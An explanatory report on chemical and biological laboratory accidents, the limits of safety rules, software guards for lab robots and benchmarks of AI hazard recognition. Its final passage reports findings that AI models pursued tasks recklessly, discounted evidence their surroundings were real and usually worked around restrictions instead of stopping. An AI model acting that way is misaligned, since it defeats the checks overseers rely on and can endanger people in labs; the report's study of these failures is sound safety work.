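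Near misses are almost entirely absent. Akitsu and Nakane (2024), in *Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures*, asked six graduate students in their own laboratory in Japan about near misses in the previous year and collected nine. In one, the tip of a glass pipette snapped during the transfer of a dangerous solution, and in another, a student tripped over the cord of a heated oil bath. The definition was broad enough to include leaving the lights on, but nine in one laboratory in a year is still many compared with the 137 accidents that Guo and colleagues found in all of China over 21 years.

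A type of failure can also seem more dangerous than it is when harmless cases go unrecorded. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* describes a study of 1,126 incidents between 1900 and 2025. The odds of a death were 148 times as high after a failure to inactivate a pathogen as after a needlestick injury. But people notice a needlestick immediately, whereas a failed inactivation that harms nobody usually goes undetected, so the true ratio is probably much lower.

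Accidents that a rule prevented leave no trace at all, which makes the share of accidents involving broken rules very hard to interpret. Suppose that rules cover a share *c* of the situations that could otherwise cause an accident, that people follow them a share *f* of the time, and that a rule always works when people follow it. The share of accidents that involve a broken rule is then

*c*(1 − *f*) / [*c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)]

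If rules cover 80% of the dangerous situations, the result depends heavily on how often people follow them:

| How often people follow the rules | Share of accidents that involve a broken rule |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 50% | 67% |

The rules are equally complete in all three rows. In the first row, they prevent nearly four-fifths of the possible accidents, but a researcher who studied only the accidents that happened might conclude that rules hardly matter.

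### Would better rules prevent most accidents?

The 16 accidents support the case for better rules and better compliance. All had at least one factor that involved a broken or missing rule, except the pilot plant accident, about which too little information is available. In the Swiss cheese model, fixing one hole can be enough to stop an accident. At Beijing, several people each had a chance to stop the project by following the university's existing rules.

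Fourteen of the same 16 accidents involved a change nobody had noticed, and in five of them people followed a rule that failed to protect them. These could be reasons to doubt that rules can do so much. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two views of them. In the first view, experts write rules in advance as complete and fixed limits on what workers may do, and managers try to stamp out violations. In the second, rules can never cover everything that happens, so skilled workers constantly adapt them to the situation, and doing this well is a large part of their competence.

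Research laboratories seem closer to the second description because their procedures change so often. At Texas Tech, the professor who divided up an oversized batch and the students who later made one were all adapting to their situation, but the students misjudged the danger. Adaptation works only if people understand the hazard, and newcomers often don't.

In a companion paper, *Working to rule or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) propose that organisations constantly monitor and revise their rules, with the people who must follow them taking part. Workers would regularly discuss the rules with their immediate supervisors, who would consult technical, safety and legal experts. The scheme would suit the problems at Dugway, where staff kept following weak protocols while test failures accumulated. Hale and Borys offered it for field testing, so it is reasonable but unproven.

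The accident data can settle two points regardless of how the cases were chosen, because each point needs only an example or two. The well-documented Dartmouth case shows that following the rules doesn't guarantee safety. The UCLA and Beijing cases show that people sometimes die from causes that existing rules covered well.

The data can't show what share of accidents better rules would prevent, partly because nobody knows how people would respond to more rules. In the simple model above, the share of dangerous situations that still lead to an accident is 1 − *cf*. If rules cover 80% of the situations and people follow them 90% of the time, that share is 28%. If a university then adds enough rules to cover 90%, but people tire of them and follow the rules only 80% of the time, the share is still 28% and the additions haven't reduced accidents. The two sides disagree largely about how often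 this happens, and none of the accident collections measured it.

Canada's reporting system could help if it split its SOP category into the three problems it now combines. But accident reports alone would not be enough, because they don't record how often people break the same rules without any harm. Somebody would have to watch ordinary laboratory work to find out. Ménard and Trant found no study that had done this, even for something as visible as whether people wear goggles and lab coats.

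## How rule-based guards for laboratory robots work and what they miss

In a robotic laboratory, software can check every command before the equipment carries it out, so following the rules no longer depends on habit or memory. In the simple model above, a rule-based guard pushes the rate of compliance towards 100%, but it does nothing about dangerous situations that no rule covers. It also depends on somebody translating each rule into a form that a computer can check, and on a state estimate (its record of what is in each vessel and how each device is set) that may be wrong.

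### From a sentence to a check

The developers of *LabGuard* start from ordinary safety sentences. Their worked example is a rule about hydrochloric acid: "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of household bleach, and mixing it with the acid releases toxic chlorine gas. A language model trained on such rules turns the sentence into a form with six fields:

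| Field | Entry for this rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the kind of check |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Links the rule to materials on the software's list |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance | Gives the test to apply |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines when the rule is active |
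| Severity | High | Sets the priority in the log |
| Response | Block | Determines what happens if the test fails |

A compiler then converts the form into a monitor, a small program that performs one check. The compiler uses the constraint type to select the check from a library and takes the substances and thresholds from the other fields. If a field is missing, a substance is not on the list or the library has no suitable check, the compiler rejects the form. This is better than guessing, but if nobody notices the rejection, the laboratory will run without the rule.

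The robot's controller proposes one small action at a time. LabGuard activates the monitors that cover that kind of action, and each monitor compares the proposed action with the current record. According to *LabGuard*, the record lists each container's substance, volume, temperature and capacity, along with the robot's position and motion. The guard then allows, modifies or blocks the action.

Suppose the robot is about to pour bleach into a beaker. If the record lists hydrochloric acid in the beaker, the guard blocks the pour. If the record lists water, the guard allows the pour, and the software adds bleach to the beaker's entry so that later checks include it.

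The language model plays no part once the robot is running, so the same record and the same action should always get the same verdict. The monitor checks the chemistry only by looking up pairs of substances in a table and doesn't simulate reactions. It would not have predicted the explosive at Bristol unless somebody had listed the liquid and the solvent as incompatible, and the published procedure needed both.

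### What LabGuard caught in replay

The developers took 203 rules from laboratory manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, and paraphrased them to make 812 training and test examples. They sorted the rules into 15 constraint types. To test the finished monitors, they scripted 100 scenarios, 70 of them unsafe and 30 safe, and replayed them with rules from different translators. The results in *LabGuard* were:

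| How the rules were translated | Unsafe scenarios caught, out of 70 | Safe scenarios stopped, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching | 34 | 9 |
| Best automatic translation | 41 | 7 |
| Perfect translation, using the human labels | 54 | 4 |

Every version missed the same 16 unsafe scenarios because none of the 15 constraint types could express the rules needed to catch them. One of the missing types would track the heat from a reaction, the hazard that destroyed the reactor at T2. Better translation can't help with these scenarios until someone adds the missing types.

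The best automatic version caught 41 of the 54 scenarios (76%) that perfectly translated rules would catch, and missed the other 13 because of translation errors. Even the perfectly translated rules stopped four of the 30 safe scenarios. If a real laboratory had false alarms that often, researchers would probably look for ways to turn the guard off.

The developers also tested the translator on rules from sources it had not trained on, such as a different kind of manual. Its score for getting the condition right fell from 87.5 to 20.4 out of 100, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught barely changed, from 58.6% to 58.2%. The score is harsh because it can mark down a correct condition that is worded differently. According to *LabGuard*, the share caught held steady because it depends mostly on activating the right check at the right moment.

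That may be true of these scenarios, but it probably also means few of them depended on the exact condition. A limit on batch size depends on it completely, because if a translator turned 100 milligrams into 100 grams, the rule would become active at the right moment but still allow the batch that exploded at Texas Tech.

### The fall from 39.5% to 23.8%

The main result in the summary of *LabGuard* is that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. Both figures come from guarded robots, so the result doesn't compare a robot with a guard to one without. The higher figure is for rules translated by a language model without special training, and the lower one is for the full system.

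Other translators in the same comparison did better than the untrained model. Unsafe events occurred in 34.2% of runs with pattern matching, which needs no language model, and in 32.4% with a much larger untrained model. The full system therefore beat pattern matching by about 10 percentage points, compared with 16 for the smaller untrained model. The results also varied by six to nine points between test sets. The full system is probably a real improvement, but almost a quarter of its runs still had an unsafe event.

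In the main simulator runs, the guard's own software counted the hazardous events, so it may have missed any that no rule covered. The developers used a separate scoring method only for one deliberately difficult pouring task. In that task, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run with the guard, and the robot completed the task 40% of the time instead of 10%. Limits on the robot's position and speed alone cut violations to 0.9 per run, so most of the reduction came from ordinary robot safety measures that involve no chemistry.

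All the tests used simulation or scripted data, so the guard had a correct record of every container. The tests therefore leave out the most common kind of failure in the 16 accidents, a change nobody had noticed. *LabGuard* states that the results do not establish safety in a real laboratory, where sensors are noisy and robots drift out of calibration.

### RABIT and the Hein Lab's robots

*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes an older guard for physical equipment, designed for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Students there write short programs to control a robot arm and the devices around it, and small mistakes in these programs can be expensive. In one case, the arm broke the glass door of a dosing device because a programmer had forgotten the command to open it first.

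RABIT uses rules that its developers wrote themselves, and it doesn't translate sentences. Before writing the rules, the developers studied three months of recorded robot commands, read the checks that researchers had already put in their programs, and asked the researchers what worried them. Eleven of the rules should suit most laboratories. For example, the arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and a heater may not exceed its set limit. Four more apply only to the Hein Lab, including one that requires a container to have solid in it before liquid is added.

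The system handles each command in this order:

1. It intercepts the command and looks up what must be true beforehand.
2. It compares those conditions with its current record, and stops the experiment if one of them fails.
3. For a movement, it also checks the destination for obstacles, or the whole path if a simulator is available.
4. It lets the command run and works out what the new state should be.
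5. It asks the devices for their actual state, and stops if the two don't match.

The last step can reveal a malfunction that no rule mentions, but it works only for things that a device can report.

Wattoo and colleagues tested RABIT in a simulator, then on a testbed with cheap robot arms and cardboard or toy versions of the equipment, and finally in the laboratory. Testing in stages let them try dangerous commands without breaking anything valuable. On the testbed, a colleague acting as an inexperienced programmer made 16 unsafe changes to working programs. RABIT caught eight of them. After the developers modified it, it caught 12, and the simulator caught one more.

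The first figure is the best guide to how RABIT would do with unfamiliar mistakes, because the developers modified the system after seeing these sixteen. Sixteen is also a small number, and Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their detection rate as the chance of catching a mistake in practice. More encouragingly, the modified version caught all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment, and the system raised no false alarms during the tests.

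The mistakes it missed at first had different causes:

- **An empty gripper.** The program left out the command to pick up a vial, and the experiment carried on without one. The gripper had no sensor to detect whether it was holding anything.
- **Two arms colliding.** Each arm had its own coordinate system, and converting between them gave an average error of 3 centimetres, which was too much to predict a collision.
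- **A vial hitting the platform.** RABIT had allowed for the size of the arm but not for the vial it was holding.
- **A skipped movement.** One arm silently ignored a command to go somewhere it couldn't reach. If the next command sends the arm straight to its following stop, it may hit whatever the detour was meant to avoid.

The developers solved the collision problem without better measurements. They either let only one arm move at a time or put a virtual wall between the two. Cautious rules like these slow the work somewhat, but they can sometimes make up for a poor state estimate because the guard doesn't need to locate both arms precisely.

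Setting up RABIT also introduced errors. A Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the team then spent about four hours finding the mistakes. One was a position entered with a minus sign instead of a plus, the kind of error RABIT is meant to catch in the programs it checks. The researcher said they could not have set up RABIT without help.

RABIT stops the experiment whenever a check fails, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues point out that stopping can be dangerous too, for instance if the arm is holding a volatile substance and somebody bumps into it. Stopping the robot also would not have halted a runaway reaction like the one at T2. Somebody therefore also has to write down a safe way for the guard to stop each kind of work.

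### Operating limits in Safe-SDL

A guard that checks one command at a time may miss a process that becomes dangerous between commands. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, addresses this with limits on the state of the whole laboratory. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which a car may drive itself. In a laboratory, the limits might cover temperatures, pressures, the positions of robots and the amounts of each material.

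A limit alone would act too late, because a reactor that is heating quickly can't stop the moment it reaches its maximum. The framework therefore also restricts how fast the process may approach the limit. If *h* measures the remaining distance to the limit, the controller must keep

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a constant that sets how cautious the controller is. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, so that *h* = 100 − *T*, and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. At 80°C, the temperature may rise by no more than 2°C per minute. At 95°C, it may rise by no more than 0.5°C per minute. If the AI system's command would break this condition, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

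The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee holds only if the model of the process is right and the controls are strong enough. T2 would have met neither condition, because the model would have left out the unknown second reaction and no command could have replaced the lost cooling. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions for new reactions, which seems right, but someone still has to decide which assumptions are conservative when nobody understands the reaction.

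The framework also puts each operation through a sequence borrowed from databases. The software logs the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the operation, and confirms that the outcome matches the plan. If a step fails, the software aborts and rolls back. This can restore its record, but it can't reverse physical changes such as the mixing of two chemicals.

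Parts of this design exist in working laboratories. In Liu and colleagues' system, for example, software checks each request against the campaign's limits, confirms that the sample exists, and compares the method with an approved list before anything reaches the instrument.

There is much less evidence that the whole framework prevents accidents. *Safe-SDL* reports no trial and leaves results from real deployments to future versions. It relies partly on benchmarks in which language models failed to recognise laboratory hazards. Those failures are a reason to use some safeguard, but they don't show that this framework works.

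Its main example is an AI system that planned to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would spike to 300°C, the software rejected the plan, and the AI system changed it to add the catalyst over 30 minutes. The example is realistic, since the operators at MFG Chemical made a similar mistake. But the account does not identify the reaction or give measurements, and it is hard to tell how much of it happened.

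*Safe-SDL* also describes an automated synthesis that made an unexpected by-product with the same molecular mass as the intended product. The instrument that checked the result measured mass, so it could not tell the two apart. The system wrongly recorded a success, went on to the next reactions and ended up with a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt. The remedy was to add an instrument that measures something other than mass.

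### Records that differ from the bench

Many of these systems depend on a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory that is supposed to stay up to date. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes an operating system for automated laboratories with "strict synchronization between the digital twin and physical reality." The by-product case suggests that this claim is too strong, because software can't correct its model for something the instruments don't measure.

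A Google team has published better evidence from a working robot. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents control of a pipetting robot through a digital twin called VERID. The software first runs every block of commands on a copy of the model, and sends it to the robot only if the simulation finds no problem. The design draws on Safe-SDL's operating limits. The team used only food colouring and water, so the experiments tested liquid handling but not the handling of dangerous chemicals.

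The simulation caught some real mistakes. In one case, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the software rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead. A person could easily have missed a difference of less than a millimetre.

However, the model left out some of the ways liquids behave. In another experiment, the robot diluted dyes in 11 steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. Dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, and some tips pressed against the well floor and became partly blocked. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5.

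An error like this grows with every step. Eleven perfect halvings dilute a liquid about 2,000 times. If each step reduces the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, eleven steps dilute it about 40 to 90 times, so the last well would be 24 to 51 times as concentrated as planned. This did no harm with food colouring, but with a toxic or reactive substance, a guard that calculated the concentration from the planned steps could have allowed an action that exceeded its own limit.

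In small transfers, dye that clung to the inside of the tips during mixing washed out later and added about 41% to the intended amount. The agent noticed that its measurements disagreed, then found the cause by designing a further experiment. In the dilution case, the agent suspected poor mixing, and a person worked out the details from a video. Neither error would have appeared in the record if Delley and colleagues had not had a separate instrument that measured the liquid itself.

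### Three accidents replayed through a guard

The same weaknesses appear when a guard is applied to real accidents. Suppose a robot had done the work in Hawaii, at Texas Tech and at Texas A&M, and a guard had checked each action against a rule someone might plausibly have written. This assumption already favors the guard, because people did the work by hand in all three cases, and software at a robot's controller would not have received any of their actions.

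**Hawaii.** The obvious rule for a guard is the researchers' own limit, which was to keep the tank at or below 140 psig. As described, LabGuard could not enforce this limit, because none of its 15 constraint types covers pressure and it doesn't record the pressure in each container. A developer could add both, but the guard would still allow all eleven fillings, because none exceeded the limit. The tank's relief valve would not have opened at those pressures either, since Merlic and colleagues report that the manufacturer had set it to open at 165 psig.

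The manufacturer's instruction to use the tank only for dry air would have worked much better. As a rule about which substances the tank may hold, it would have blocked the first attempt to add hydrogen. But someone would have had to load the manual for this tank, a small job but easy to skip for an inexpensive part.

A general rule against combining hydrogen and oxygen would have blocked the filling when oxygen was added. But the bacteria needed both gases, so the laboratory would have had to write an exception. If the exception allowed the mixture for growing bacteria and set no limit on how much the laboratory could store, the guard would have allowed the tank to be filled. A rule based on the measured composition would have acted too late. Ekins-Coward waited 30 to 60 minutes after each filling for the gases to mix before she took a sample, and by then the tank already held an explosive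 mixture.

In the Texas Tech case, a compiler couldn't turn the students' phrase "very small amounts" into a check because it contains no number. The compiler would have to reject the rule unless the translator made up a number.

The professors' limit of 100 milligrams is easy to turn into a rule once somebody writes it down. If the students had entered a planned batch of 10 grams, the guard would have blocked it before they started. It would also have blocked many of their ordinary batches, which ran up to 300 milligrams. Blocking those would have been annoying, but it might have been the guard's most useful effect, because the students and professors would have discovered weeks earlier that they had different limits in mind.

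The guard would have been less useful once the powder existed. The Chemical Safety Board found that nobody weighed the product, so the record would have had no measured amount for the mortar. A designer must decide in advance how the guard handles a blank. Treating it as zero allows the stirring, while treating it as unknown blocks the stirring along with a great deal of harmless work. The rule must also cover the right actions, since a limit only on making the compound would not apply to stirring it.

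A sensible rule for the nitrogen cylinder at Texas A&M would forbid refilling it unless it had a working pressure-relief device. If the laboratory had taken its record from the original specification, the record would have listed the relief devices, and a guard relying on it would have allowed the refill. The same rule would have blocked the refill if the record had correctly listed two brass plugs instead.

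RABIT's comparison between expected and actual states would not have helped, because a brass plug has no electronics to report its presence. CCPS's *Don’t let a gas cylinder become a rocket!* (2006) advised a management of change review before anyone modifies such equipment, and told people to report cylinders that looked altered. Software could require the review only if the person fitting the plugs recorded the change in it. A rule requiring a visual check of the fittings before every refill would have been better, since the plugs were visible. An annual inspection might not have been enough, because somebody could have fitted the plugs the day after it.

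The table summarises the verdicts. Each one assumes that the software works as intended.

| Accident | Rule | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Keep the tank at or below 140 psig | 117 psig, which is correct | Pass |
| Hawaii | Put only dry air in this tank | Hydrogen is next, which is correct | Block |
| Hawaii | Do not combine hydrogen and oxygen, except to grow bacteria | Both gases and their purpose, which are correct | Pass |
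| Texas Tech | Work with very small amounts | Any amount | None, because the rule does not compile |
| Texas Tech | Make no more than 100 mg | A planned batch of 10 g | Block |
| Texas Tech | Do not stir more than 100 mg | No measured amount | Depends on how the guard treats a blank |
| Texas A&M | Refill only if a relief device is in place | Relief devices, which is wrong | Pass |
| Texas A&M | Refill only if a relief device is in place | Brass plugs, which is correct | Block |

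These rules benefit from hindsight. The rule about dry air looks like the obvious choice mainly because of what happened later. Someone writing rules for the Hawaii laboratory in 2015 might well have started with the pressure limit, which was printed in the tank's specifications and easy to measure.

### Coverage, translation and state

A guard catches a dangerous action only if a suitable rule exists, the software has translated it correctly, and the record is right about the facts the rule depends on. The chance of a catch is therefore roughly

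*P*(catch) = *C* × *T* × *S*

Here *C* is the share of dangerous actions that some rule covers. *T* is the share of covered actions for which the translation is correct, and *S* is the share of the actions that meet both conditions for which the state estimate is also correct.

In the *LabGuard* replay, the first term, coverage, was 54 out of 70 (77%), and the second, correct translation, was 41 out of 54 (76%). *S* was 100% because the data were scripted. Nobody has measured *S* for a working chemistry laboratory, so the lower values in this table are only illustrations.

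| Coverage | Correct translation | Correct state | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 76% | 100% | 59% |
| 77% | 76% | 90% | 53% |
| 77% | 76% | 70% | 41% |
| 77% | 100% | 70% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the guard misses 30% of the dangers because its record is wrong, even though every danger has a perfectly translated rule. Better sensors might lower that figure, but more work on the rules would not.

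The coverage figure is probably too high for real laboratories. LabGuard's developers wrote both the rule types and the scenarios, so they could only include dangers they had thought of. Only 15 of the 64 causal factors in the 16 accidents involved someone breaking an existing written rule, and a guard loaded only with the rules of the time would have done little about many of the others.

The terms may not be independent either, so it can be misleading to measure each one separately and multiply the averages. Routine work tends to have good rules, familiar wording and reliable records, while new work may lack all three. Suppose that half of the dangerous actions come from each kind of work:

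| | Routine work | New work | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct translation | 95% | 60% | 78% |
| Correct state | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Chance of a catch | 88% | 13% | 51% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 40%, below the true figure of 51%. Both numbers overstate how well the guard would work in a new experiment, where it would catch about one danger in eight. A laboratory that tested its guard mostly on routine work could easily conclude that it was nearly 90% effective.

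Repeated checks are not independent when they all apply the same rule. In Hawaii, a guard would have had eleven chances to stop the work, but it would have compared every filling with the same pressure limit and passed it for the same reason. If the checks had been independent, each with a 50% chance of catching the hazard, the chance of missing it all eleven times would have been about one in 2,000.

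## How well AI agents recognise laboratory hazards

Anyone who knew how hydrogen and oxygen behave could have objected to the first filling of the Hawaii tank, regardless of the pressure limit. An AI agent might also object to such a plan. Language models are trained on far more chemistry than any list of rules contains, so a laboratory could have one review each plan, or rely on the agent that writes the plans to recognise hazards itself.

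The benefit depends on which dangers the agent notices. If a guard catches a share *G* of dangerous actions, and the agent catches a share *A* of the ones the guard misses, then together they catch

*G* + (1 − *G*) × *A*

In the LabGuard replay, *G* was 59%. At that level, an agent that caught two-thirds of the guard's misses would raise the total to 86%, but one that caught a tenth would raise it only to 63%. Even a well-informed agent could end up near the lower figure, because models learn much of what they know about safety from the same manuals and standards that people use to write a guard's rules. Nobody appears to have measured *A*. The closest evidence comes from two benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for comparing models.

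### Questions on paper

The older benchmark comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*. Its 2026 version covers 19 models, none newer than early 2025. Some questions are multiple choice, as in a safety course. Others describe a laboratory scene and ask the model to list the hazards, or to predict what a particular unsafe action would cause. The best scores were:

| Task | Questions | Best model | Score |
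|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 632 | GPT-4o | 86.6% |
| Multiple choice with a picture | 133 | GPT-4o | 85.0% |
| Predict the result of an unsafe action | 1,512 | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |
| List the hazards in a scene | 1,616 | GPT-4o-mini | 67.9% |

The first three tasks point the model towards the danger, and only the last requires it to find hazards itself, as it must when reviewing a plan. On that task, models averaged 70% on the most common hazards but 53% on ways the work could be done improperly.

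GPT-4o-mini probably came first because it listed more hazards. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. A long list is more likely to include the right answer, but a researcher who gets thirty warnings about every experiment will soon stop reading them.

It is hard to infer the risk of accidents from these scores. In one scene, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers. GPT-4o repeatedly flagged fire, the hazard most likely to destroy the room, but lost marks for omitting burns from hot containers and the effects of breathing the vapour.

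Zhou and colleagues also gave models relevant safety documents to consult, and this often lowered their scores. They suspected that general advice distracted the models from the details of the question. The result counts against expecting an agent to be safe because it can look everything up, although it may not apply to newer models, or to an agent reading the specific manual for its task. Developers have released several generations of models since this test, and the written questions would probably be much easier for current ones.

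### Pictures and plans

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) made the test more like a robot's work. They used a robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists to photograph a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and built 164 tasks around the pictures. Some tasks were harmless. The correct response to the moderately dangerous ones was to stop and alert a person, and to the most dangerous ones, to refuse.

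The 33 models answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures. In longer answers, they listed what was unsafe, rated the danger and wrote a plan. Sun and colleagues averaged ten measures of these longer answers into a safety score. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the main models and for people trained in the field.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Danger rated correctly in the riskier tasks |
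|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0 |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest multiple-choice score of any model but underestimated the danger in nearly half of the riskier tasks. On average, the models' safety scores were 32 points lower than their multiple-choice scores. The gap was less than five points for the trained people tested, which suggests that the models' larger gap isn't just due to the two scores measuring different things.

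GPT-5.2 had the highest safety score. On average it found about 70% of the unsafe factors that the human annotators listed, but only 42% of the factors it named were on their list. Some of the rest may have been real hazards that the annotators left out. Even so, an agent like this would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. The percentages in the last column suggest a set of about 70 tasks, which would mean that only seven separate Gemini 3 Pro from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also helped to generate the tasks, which may have favoured it. GPT-4o, which marked some of the answers, was lenient. It gave GPT-5.2's plans 87 out of 100 and people's plans 88, but only half of GPT-5.2's plans matched what the experts had written, compared with 85% of people's.

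When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety standards from the instructions they gave to GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, both models did substantially worse. So the models had partly been applying the rules they were given rather than working out the danger for themselves. Both models are now old, and the experiment is worth repeating on current ones, because a model that didn't need to be given the standards would be much more useful in situations the rules don't cover.

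The models also had trouble with glass. Maps of their attention showed that they focused on solid, high-contrast objects and neglected transparent containers. Such maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but sharper images and close-up views from the wrist cameras both helped, which is consistent with the models overlooking transparent objects.

### Causes that neither benchmark tests

Both benchmarks give the model the evidence it needs. Zhou and colleagues put it in the description, and Sun and colleagues moved the robot until at least one camera had a clear view of every object named in the task. By contrast, an unnoticed state change contributed to 14 of the 16 accidents, and such changes go unnoticed because the evidence is missing or nobody has looked at it. A model with a good camera might have spotted the brass plugs on the Texas A&M cylinder, but no camera would have shown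 it the static charge in Hawaii or the living spores in Dugway's certified stock.

Neither benchmark can catch errors in official advice, because both take their correct answers from it. In 1996, an examiner working from the supplier's data sheet would have given full marks to a model that recommended rubber gloves for dimethylmercury. *LABSHIELD* takes its safety criteria from OSHA's Laboratory Standard, which barely covers explosives, and from an international system of hazard labels, which does cover them.

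The tests are also short. In Hawaii, the electric shocks came weeks before the explosion and the small vessel ignited the day before, and the danger was clearest when those events were considered together. Neither benchmark follows an experiment for weeks to see whether a model connects such warnings, or what it does after something blocks its work.

### What agents noticed in working laboratories

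Agents running real equipment have caught some changes that had gone unnoticed. In Liu and colleagues' campaign, the agent measured 28 small reactions on one plate. Two gave no usable data, and the agent flagged both as possible failed transfers, meaning the sample had probably not reached the instrument. It flagged a third as a poor sample, and the yield comparison left that one out. A guard that checked only the commands would have passed all three, because nothing was wrong with the commands.

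The agent found these problems afterwards, from the results. That is acceptable for a dye reaction in 0.2 millilitres of liquid, but it would be too late for a tank of hydrogen and oxygen. The repair was also incomplete. When the researcher asked for both failed wells to be repeated, the software rejected one request because somebody was operating the instrument directly, and the log shows no new attempt at the other.

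The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls during the campaign. Half were repeats: three identical calls in a row and three requests for wells already in the queue. Liu and colleagues included the check for identical calls to prevent a runaway loop, a real concern because the agent once worked for nearly eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher. None of the checks covered whether the chemistry was dangerous, which people had settled when they designed and prepared the plate.

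*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that carries out experiments on DNA. One of its agents wrote the program for a test that involves warming small tubes of liquid. The agent added a step to close the lids without being told to, apparently because an open tube would lose liquid to evaporation. Knowing to close the lids is what Collins calls relational knowledge, the sort that experts forget to write down. The agent also found a missing transfer in its program that would have left the machines heating and measuring empty tubes.

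Those are good catches, but they concern routine molecular biology, which many textbooks and protocols describe. The hexane-wetted powder at Texas Tech was a new compound, and nobody there knew how it behaved in bulk, so an agent would have had much less information to draw on.

### What people still supplied and repaired

Wu and colleagues describe AutoDNA's workflow as running without human intervention. That fairly describes the planning, but people did a good deal of work around it. The system's final paper appeared in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to Turner's (2026) account of that paper in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

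Even a low failure rate can make at least one failure likely over a long run. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to write a digital message into DNA and read it back, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (Jiang, 2026). If each operation had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failing, the run would have a 68% chance of at least one failure. A 50% chance of no failures would require a failure rate of about one in 16,000.

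OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had similar experiences when GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of protein-making mixtures for Ginkgo's robots. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that people mostly just prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. But in the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from supposedly identical mixtures varied by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, found ways to stop some ingredients settling out and diluted others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The typical variation then fell to 17%.

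In the same project, GPT-5 was given some new ingredients and tried to fit in so many that its recipe called for a negative amount of water, as an OpenAI researcher recalls in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The designs went through software meant to ensure that the robots could physically carry them out, but it was Ginkgo's staff who noticed the problem. They ran the experiments anyway at a slightly larger total volume, which was harmless in reactions of 20 microlitres. Enlarging a batch to get around an obstacle would deserve a review if it involved an energetic compound.

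People also bypass the software. In Liu and colleagues' paper, a researcher approved a limit of 20 measurements, then decided about 20 minutes later to measure everything. The agent stayed within its limits throughout, but the interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit of 30 was entered directly into the underlying record without going through the approval step.

Other developers have also learned not to trust a model with every step. AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns ordinary requests into procedures for a liquid-handling robot. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) reports that models could forget their original instructions during long conversations, so the developers added an agent to check the finished procedure. They used ordinary code to produce the robot's command file because models made mistakes in it, and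 a person still chooses hardware options such as pipette tip size. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably forget less. But the system's instruction to cap volatile solvents is given in the same way, so it offers no protection if the model forgets it.

### Agents that meet an obstacle

Recognising a hazard helps only if the agent then stops. Some relevant evidence comes from AI models working on computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that Anthropic's models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that the company's models usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

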